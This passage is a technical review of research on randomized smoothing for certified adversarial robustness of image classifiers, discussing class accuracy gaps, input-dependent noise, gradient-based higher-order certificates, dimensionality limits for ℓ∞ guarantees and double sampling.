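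Augmentation helps because it enlarges the regions of compact classes, which smoothing then shrinks. The two effects need not cancel, and with enough noise, augmentation can enlarge those regions too much. This happens in a one-dimensional case of the kind Mohapatra and colleagues analyze, where class A has 50 training points at 0 and class B has 45 at −1 and 5 at 20. At σ = 1, an ideal classifier trained on noisy copies and then smoothed gets every point right. At σ = 3, the copies from 0 and −1 overlap so much that the classifier assigns −1 to class A, because A has 50 points at 0 and B has only 45 at −1. Accuracy stays at 100% on class A but falls to 10% on class B.

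Standard augmentation uses one noisy copy of each image per training step. To check whether this was too crude, Mohapatra and colleagues also trained with 10, 25 and 50 copies. The entries are the percentage accuracies of the worst and best classes.

| Noisy copies per image | σ = 0.12 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67–94 | 55–90 | 46–84 | 22–73 |
| 10 | 76–96 | 68–92 | 51–84 | 28–74 |
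| 25 | 78–96 | 65–93 | 52–81 | 27–72 |
| 50 | 68–97 | 48–84 | 0–87 | 3–64 |

Using 10 or 25 copies narrows the gap somewhat, though less at high noise. Mohapatra and colleagues see the collapse at 50 copies as a sign of a more fundamental problem with augmentation. It seems more likely that training failed, since using 50 copies only gives a more precise estimate of the same training objective than using 25.

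### Does a class disappear at σ = 0.71?

Mohapatra and colleagues also claim that in practice a class can lose its entire certifiable region at a noise level of about 0.71. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, all images lie in a unit cube, and the smallest ball containing it has radius √d/2. The paper prints √(d/2), which would give a different answer. The usual certificate treats all rival classes as one, so c is 2, and the formula gives 1/√2, or about 0.71, in any number of dimensions.

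This follows only if the class's decision region lies inside that ball, which need not be true for a trained network. A network assigns a class to every point in the input space, including points that are not valid images. Noise augmentation trains it to classify points far outside the cube correctly. At σ = 1, a noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image lies about 55 units from the original, while the ball has a radius of 28.

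The class accuracies are also evidence against the assumption. A region that filled the whole ball would vanish near σ = 0.50, and one that filled only the cube would lose its majority at about σ = 0.14. But at σ = 1.00, 20.8% of the worst class's images were still classified correctly. The theorem is sound, but 0.71 is not a threshold for real networks.

### Smoothing, or classes that are hard anyway?

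The theory would explain the class gap if cats occupied a compact region and ships a more open one. Mohapatra and colleagues suggest that geometry of this kind is the cause, but they don't measure the shape of any real class's region. Cats may instead be harder to recognize. The unsmoothed network already had a gap of 18 points, and adversarial training, which involves no smoothing at prediction time, hurts the same classes. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) compares smoothing with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and both have high error rates on cats and dogs and low ones on cars and ships.

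Voting can still widen a gap that already exists. Suppose the base classifier is right on 60% of the noisy copies of every ship and 40% of the noisy copies of every cat. The smoothed classifier then gets every ship right and cannot certify any cat, so the gap grows from 20 points to 100. Measuring how much voting widens the gap would require each class's accuracy on single noisy copies, before the vote, which *Hidden Cost* does not report.

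Much of the overall loss in accuracy comes from abstentions, images on which the procedure declines to answer. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, counted abstentions and wrong answers separately in the standard evaluation. As σ rose from 0.12 to 1.00, accuracy fell from 81.4% to 47.2%. Both figures are nearly the same as the averages implied by Mohapatra and colleagues' radii. Abstentions rose from 3.8% to 29.0%, which accounts for almost three quarters of the drop, while wrong answers rose only from 14.8% to 23.8%.

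Some of these images could still be certified. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that separate bounds on the top two classes can certify a radius even when the top class wins fewer than half of the copies. Neither study reports whether abstentions are more common among cats, but it seems likely. If they are, using separate bounds would also narrow the gap between classes.

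*Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020), a parallel study from the same month, attributed more of the accuracy loss to training. It examined overall accuracy rather than class gaps. Gao and colleagues proved that beyond a critical noise level, training with noise augmentation can no longer fit every labeling of the training data that the same type of model could fit without noise, as class B's points at −1 in the example above illustrate. In their experiments, augmentation alone gave some protection against attacks, and smoothing was ineffective without it. Mohapatra and colleagues agree that smoothing needs augmentation, but they treat augmentation mainly as an incomplete remedy for the effects of smoothing, whereas Gao and colleagues see it as a source of the accuracy loss.

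The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in *Hidden Cost*. The noise levels needed for large radii harm some classes much more than others, but how much of this harm comes from shrinking regions is still unknown.

### Noise that depends on the image

Mohapatra and colleagues recommend avoiding large σ and adapting noise augmentation to the geometry of the data. Other researchers tried to adapt the smoothing noise itself, using little noise for images near a decision boundary and more for those farther away. In *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020) chose, for each image, the σ that gave the largest radius. Without any retraining, this raised the best certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by 5.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 on ImageNet.

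The smoothing theorem assumes the same σ for the original and the perturbed image, so the certificate may be false if an attacker's change to the image also changes σ. Alfarra and colleagues added a memory of earlier inputs, their predictions and their certified regions. A new input that falls inside an earlier region gets the earlier prediction, and the program trims any regions that conflict. They never found a conflict in their experiments, but in principle the prediction for an image can now depend on which images came before it.

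Súkeník and colleagues found that σ can hardly vary at all without a memory. When the dimension d is high, noise vectors lie in a thin shell of radius σ√d. If two noise levels differ by more than a few percent, their shells barely overlap, so the votes counted at one level give almost no information about the other. For a CIFAR-10 image whose top class gets 99.9% of the votes, no certificate can cover a point where σ is more than 4.7% lower than at the image itself. On ImageNet the limit is 0.6%.

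They then built a valid method in which σ changes slowly enough for the certificates to hold. It certified some images beyond the usual cap on the radius but barely narrowed the gap between classes. At a base noise level of 0.50, the standard deviation of the class accuracies on CIFAR-10 was 12.0 points, against 12.2 with constant noise. The dual smoothing method of Sun and colleagues avoids the limit on how fast σ can change, since its σ has to stay constant only near each image. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) repeats the warning about unsound versions. Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023), in *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, add that most methods of this kind make an already slow procedure slower.

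### Training for the weak classes

Changes to training have helped weak classes more. In *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) let the user specify which mistakes are most serious and add a training penalty when the certified radius against those mistakes is too small. For one vulnerable CIFAR-10 class at σ = 0.5, their method raised the share of images certified at radius 0.5 to 54.8%, from 22.3% with ordinary noise augmentation. Overall accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.5%. Giving the class more weight in training was enough to reach 50.6%, but it lowered overall accuracy by about one point.

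This is the best evidence that smoothing does not determine the class gap, since the smoothing noise was the same throughout. The other nine classes could still have lost some of their larger radii, because the overall figure counts every correct answer with a positive radius, however small. On a set of skin-lesion photographs, the method raised the certified share of malignant cases from 11.8% to 34.4%, which still leaves about two thirds without a certificate.

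Xin and colleagues' method requires the user to choose the classes to protect. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) instead targets whichever class is worst. It derives an upper bound on that class's error from the smoothed classifier's confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier mistakes each class for each of the others. Training penalizes the matrix's largest eigenvalue.

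Better denoisers, such as the diffusion models that raised ImageNet accuracy after 2022, can counter the shrinkage by extending a class's decision region far beyond the clean images. Every noisy image that the denoiser restores correctly becomes part of the right class's region. But a denoiser may also restore a noisy image of a cat as a dog, and the ImageNet scores are averages over all classes, so they do not show whether the gap between classes has narrowed.

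Pal and Sulam (2023) developed a better theory of noise augmentation in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*. They analyzed two-class problems with an ideal learner and found that the benefit depends on the distance between separate regions of the same class. If the regions are far apart, training with noise shrinks each one and smoothing shrinks it again, so augmentation only does harm. If they are close together, noise from neighboring regions fills the gaps between them, and augmentation can help. Their experiments suggest that the regions are close together in real image data. They also found that the training noise need not match the smoothing noise, and that choosing the two levels separately improved results on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Mohapatra and colleagues used the same level for both in their main CIFAR-10 experiment, so some of the accuracy loss they measured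 may have been avoidable.

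## The group's extension: larger certified regions from gradient information

Seven months after the critique, the same six authors extended the technique they had criticized. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) certifies a larger region around each image without changing the noise or the smoothed classifier. The standard certificate uses only the top class's share of the noisy copies. The new certificate also uses the gradient of that share, which describes how the share changes when the image changes slightly.

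### Why ℓ∞ certificates shrink with dimension

The extension responds to three papers from February 2020 on ℓp norms with p above 2, especially ℓ∞. If an image has d pixel values, the corners of an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε lie at an ℓ2 distance of ε√d from its center. An ℓ2 certificate therefore gives an ℓ∞ radius only 1/√d as large. On ImageNet, √d is 388, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 becomes an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0013, a third of one brightness level in an 8-bit image.

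Changing the noise distribution cannot solve this problem. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020), Yang, Duan and colleagues proved that certificates based only on class probabilities cannot reach useful accuracy at ℓp radii above the order of d^(1/p − 1/2), which is 1/√d for ℓ∞. Their result covers every noise distribution, even one that varies from input to input. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) derives the same rate for noise drawn independently for each pixel. Gaussian noise therefore already has essentially the best possible dependence on d.

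Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) showed in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that to guarantee an ℓ∞ radius ε for every possible base classifier, the noise variance in 99% of the pixels must grow in proportion to ε²d. A common target is a change of eight brightness levels in every pixel value, which on ImageNet requires an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. With 100,000 noisy copies, smoothing can certify a radius of at most 3.8σ, so σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the full range of a pixel value.

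### What the gradient rules out

Mohapatra and colleagues add conditions to the worst-case search behind the standard certificate. The search considers all smoothed classifiers that match every measurement at the image and finds the lowest top-class probability that any of them gives at a nearby point. If this value exceeds one half, the point belongs to the certified region. Each extra measurement removes candidates, so it can enlarge the region but never shrink it.

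When only the class probability pA is known, the worst case is a linear classifier. This classifier also has the steepest gradient possible for that pA, φ(Φ⁻¹(pA))/σ, where φ is the standard normal density, so a smaller measured gradient rules it out. Some of the noisy copies that the top class loses must then lie on the side of the image away from the attacker's point, and the worst-case region for the top class becomes a slab between two parallel planes.

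To see why, let x be the position along the attacker's direction in units of σ, with the image at x = 0 and the attacker's point at x = r. As in the standard proof, the worst region is the set of points where the ratio of the shifted noise density to the original density is below a threshold. This ratio grows exponentially with x. The condition on pA adds a constant to the threshold, and the condition on the gradient adds a term proportional to x, so the threshold is a straight line. The slab has two walls because an exponential curve can cross a straight line at most twice.

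The most dangerous direction is directly against the gradient. If the slab runs from w2 to w1 in that direction, the certified ℓ2 radius is rσ, where

Φ(w1) − Φ(w2) = pA,

φ(w1) − φ(w2) = σ‖∇pA‖₂,

Φ(w1 − r) − Φ(w2 − r) = 1/2.

The first two equations determine the slab, and the third finds the distance at which the top class loses its majority.

Suppose pA is 0.8, which gives a standard radius of 0.84σ. If the gradient is zero, the slab must be symmetric, with 10% of the noise beyond each wall, so the walls lie at −1.28σ and 1.28σ. Moving the image onto one wall would put half of the noise beyond that wall and another 0.5% beyond the other, so the class loses its majority slightly earlier, at 1.27σ. The radius falls to about 1.01σ when the gradient is half its maximum, and to the standard 0.84σ when the gradient is at its maximum.

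The gain depends strongly on pA. These radii are in units of σ:

| Class probability pA | Standard radius | Radius with zero gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.28 | 1.64 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 2.58 |

The last column is also an upper limit. In *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) independently derived the same ℓ2 certificate in the same month and proved that no larger radius follows from pA and the gradient. (They also give the correct sign in the second equation above, where the group's paper has it reversed.) They call it a fundamental negative result that the possible gain is so small. The gradient can be zero even when the lost copies are not spread evenly around the image, because two regions on opposite sides can balance each other. At best, the gradient therefore helps about as much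 as halving the share of lost copies would.

### A larger region, even where the ℓ2 radius stays the same

For a linear classifier, the gradient takes its maximum value. The ℓ2 radius cannot grow because the standard radius already reaches the true boundary, but the certified region expands from a ball to the entire half-space on the correct side. This can greatly increase the radius in other norms.

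For a linear classifier on CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the ℓ2 ball alone certifies an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.009. If the classifier gives every pixel value equal weight, the half-space raises the ℓ1 radius to 27.7 and leaves the ℓ∞ radius unchanged. If it uses only one pixel value, the ℓ1 radius stays at 0.5 and the ℓ∞ radius rises to 0.5.

For classifiers in general, Mohapatra and colleagues prove that the region is convex and extends least in the direction opposite to the gradient. Because the region is convex, an ℓ1 or ℓ∞ ball is safe if its corners are. Each corner of the ℓ1 ball represents a change to a single pixel value. When the gradient involves many pixels, no such change points directly against it, so the ℓ1 radius can grow even if the ℓ2 radius does not.

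### All derivatives would be enough, in principle

Gaussian smoothing makes the class probabilities so smooth that their Taylor series at one image converge to the correct values everywhere. The derivatives of all orders at that image therefore determine the whole smoothed classifier. A certificate that used all of them would cover every point where the base classifier still assigns more than half of the noisy copies to the top class. The three impossibility results cannot extend to such a certificate, because it uses derivatives as well as class probabilities.

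This is not a practical way to avoid them, because the second derivatives alone number 4.7 million for a CIFAR-10 image and 11 billion for an ImageNet image. Even an exact certificate cannot exceed the smoothed classifier's minimum distortion, which may be small, so Mohapatra and colleagues are wrong to infer that an exact region would give large radii in every norm.

### Estimating the gradient from votes

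The base classifier returns only labels, so the method has to estimate the gradient from which noisy copies of the image the classifier assigns to the top class. The gradient equals the average of the noise vectors divided by σ², where the vector for any copy given a different label is replaced with zero. Estimating the whole gradient well would take about 10 billion copies per image on CIFAR-10 and nearly a trillion on ImageNet.

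Mohapatra and colleagues avoid this by estimating only the norms used in the certificate. For the ℓ2 norm, they average two independent batches of copies separately and take the dot product of the two averages. Because the batches are independent, their random errors mostly cancel, and the required number of copies grows with √d instead of d. An ImageNet image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image but requires only about seven times as many copies. Levine and colleagues' estimator requires a number of copies proportional to d, and they acknowledge that the group's estimator is tighter.

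Even so, the estimate is too coarse to help with confident predictions. By the group's formula, if the true gradient is zero, sampling 200,000 noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image can only establish that it is at most about 0.04/σ. At pA = 0.8, where the gradient could be as large as 0.28/σ, this bound would raise the radius from 0.84σ to about 1.18σ. At pA = 0.99, the gradient cannot exceed 0.027/σ anyway, so the bound does not enlarge the radius.

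### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The experiments reused the networks of Cohen and colleagues. They used 200,000 copies of each image for CIFAR-10 and 1,250,000 for ImageNet, with a failure probability α of 0.001. At the speed Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019, each ImageNet image would take about 23 minutes.

Certified accuracy improved marginally for ℓ2 perturbations, but much more for ℓ1 perturbations and for ℓ2 perturbations that change only the red color channel. On ImageNet, most of the gains came at small radii. Mohapatra and colleagues suspect that the width of their estimates is one cause. In projections for up to 6.4 million copies, the gains moved to larger radii, though not to the largest.

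For ℓ∞, the certificate needs the gradient's ℓ1 norm, and estimating that norm still takes a number of copies proportional to d. With 4 million copies per CIFAR-10 image, the method achieved a small gain. Otherwise, the practical ℓ∞ radius remains the ℓ2 radius divided by √d. Mohapatra and colleagues describe the gain as an improvement over the best radius possible with existing methods. But the impossibility results establish only how the limit scales with d, up to a constant factor, so a small gain at one image size does not show that the method has passed the limit.

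The ℓ1 results are better than before but still trail those of methods designed for ℓ1. Yang and colleagues used uniform noise and certified 42% of ImageNet images at ℓ1 radius 2.0, or 48% with a further training technique. The baseline for the Gaussian classifiers of Cohen and colleagues is 19%, since their ℓ2 certificate at that radius also covers the ℓ1 ball. Mohapatra and colleagues acknowledge the gap but note that uniform noise does poorly on ℓ2. They argue that their method gives one classifier good certificates in several norms, which is useful if the defender does not know what kind of perturbation to expect.

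### Other information about the noisy copies

On MNIST digits reduced to 7 by 7 pixels, Levine and colleagues' gradient method needed 10 million noisy copies before it helped significantly, so they looked for a measurement that needed fewer. Their alternative, dipole smoothing, tests noise in opposite pairs, adding each noise vector to the image and also subtracting it. If the base classifier is wrong on both copies, the two errors lie on opposite sides of the image, and an attacker cannot move toward both. The number of copies needed does not depend on d. Dipole smoothing produced modest gains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, mainly for images with small radii.

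Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, instead measured the class probability under a second noise distribution. They assume that the base classifier makes no errors on noisy copies within a certain distance of the image, and that a fixed share of Gaussian noise falls within that distance. For large input dimension d, they prove an ℓ2 radius of at least 0.02σ√d. At ImageNet's size that would be 7.8σ, about twice the usual cap. A radius growing with √d would also keep the ℓ∞ radius from shrinking as d grows.

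The proof requires a different smoothing noise, whose length varies much more than that of Gaussian noise. Li and colleagues prove that no certification method can achieve this growth with standard Gaussian noise. Suppose the base classifier is right only inside a ball that holds most of the noise. Gaussian noise vectors all have nearly the same length, so a shift proportional to the fourth root of d is enough to push half of them out. The smoothed classifier changes its answer there, so even a certificate that used every derivative could not go further.

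Sampling removes most of the theoretical advantage, because no finite number of copies can prove that the base classifier makes no errors nearby. Li and colleagues still improved on the standard certificate for the same classifiers, using 100,000 copies in total for each method. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, for networks trained with noise augmentation. The last column repeats the best results of Cohen and colleagues.

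| ℓ2 radius | New noise, standard certificate | New noise, double sampling | Gaussian noise, standard certificate (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47.0 | 48.4 | 49 |
| 1.0 | 33.2 | 35.3 | 37 |
| 2.0 | 13.7 | 18.7 | 19 |
| 3.0 | 3.6 | 5.7 | 12 |

The test images differ, so small differences in the last column mean little. But double sampling seems mainly to recover what the new noise loses. Li and colleagues acknowledge that standard Gaussian noise with strong training does as well or slightly better.

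In *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*, Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) varied the exponent in the noise density and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 6.4 percentage points over the original double sampling. Smaller exponents give better bounds when the base classifier makes almost no errors near the image, and larger ones do when it makes more. Larger exponents did better on real classifiers, which suggests that the assumption behind the √d result holds only loosely in practice.

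*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes a bound that limits the certified ℓ2 radius to 5/√d times the radius of a ball that holds roughly a share pA of the noise. For Gaussian noise, that ball has a radius of about σ√d, so the √d terms cancel and the limit is about 5σ in any high dimension. The bound therefore doesn't support, for Gaussian noise, the paper's conclusion that the certified radius diminishes as d grows.

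*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* attributes part of the remaining gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack to the base classifier's smoothness, which the standard theorem does not use. A known limit on how fast the classifier's output scores can change gives a larger certified radius. Using estimated limits brought certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 closer to accuracy under attack, but the resulting radii are not guarantees, because an estimate may be too low. For one 110-layer network, the estimate was 19, while the limit provable with simple layer-by-layer bounds was 9.7 billion. The paper's other improvement keeps the guarantee. It groups unlikely classes before computing confidence bounds, so α is divided among three to five groups instead of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

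Work on the shape of certified regions continues, most recently with *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026).

### The group's warning about certificates

*Higher-Order Certification* ends with an unusually blunt impact statement. Daniel and his five co-authors hope that certificates covering several kinds of perturbation will make AI more trustworthy. But they warn that a robustness guarantee "does not mean we understand the model or that it is completely safe", and that such certificates could create a false sense of security and lead to premature use in self-driving cars or air traffic control.

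Their main reason is that robustness and accuracy are separate properties. A classifier can give the same wrong answer throughout a certified ball, and a certificate at one image does not show how accurate the classifier is in situations missing from the training data. They also list unfairness and the difficulty of explaining a model's decisions among the remaining problems. They add that an inexperienced user may not notice which perturbations a guarantee does not cover.
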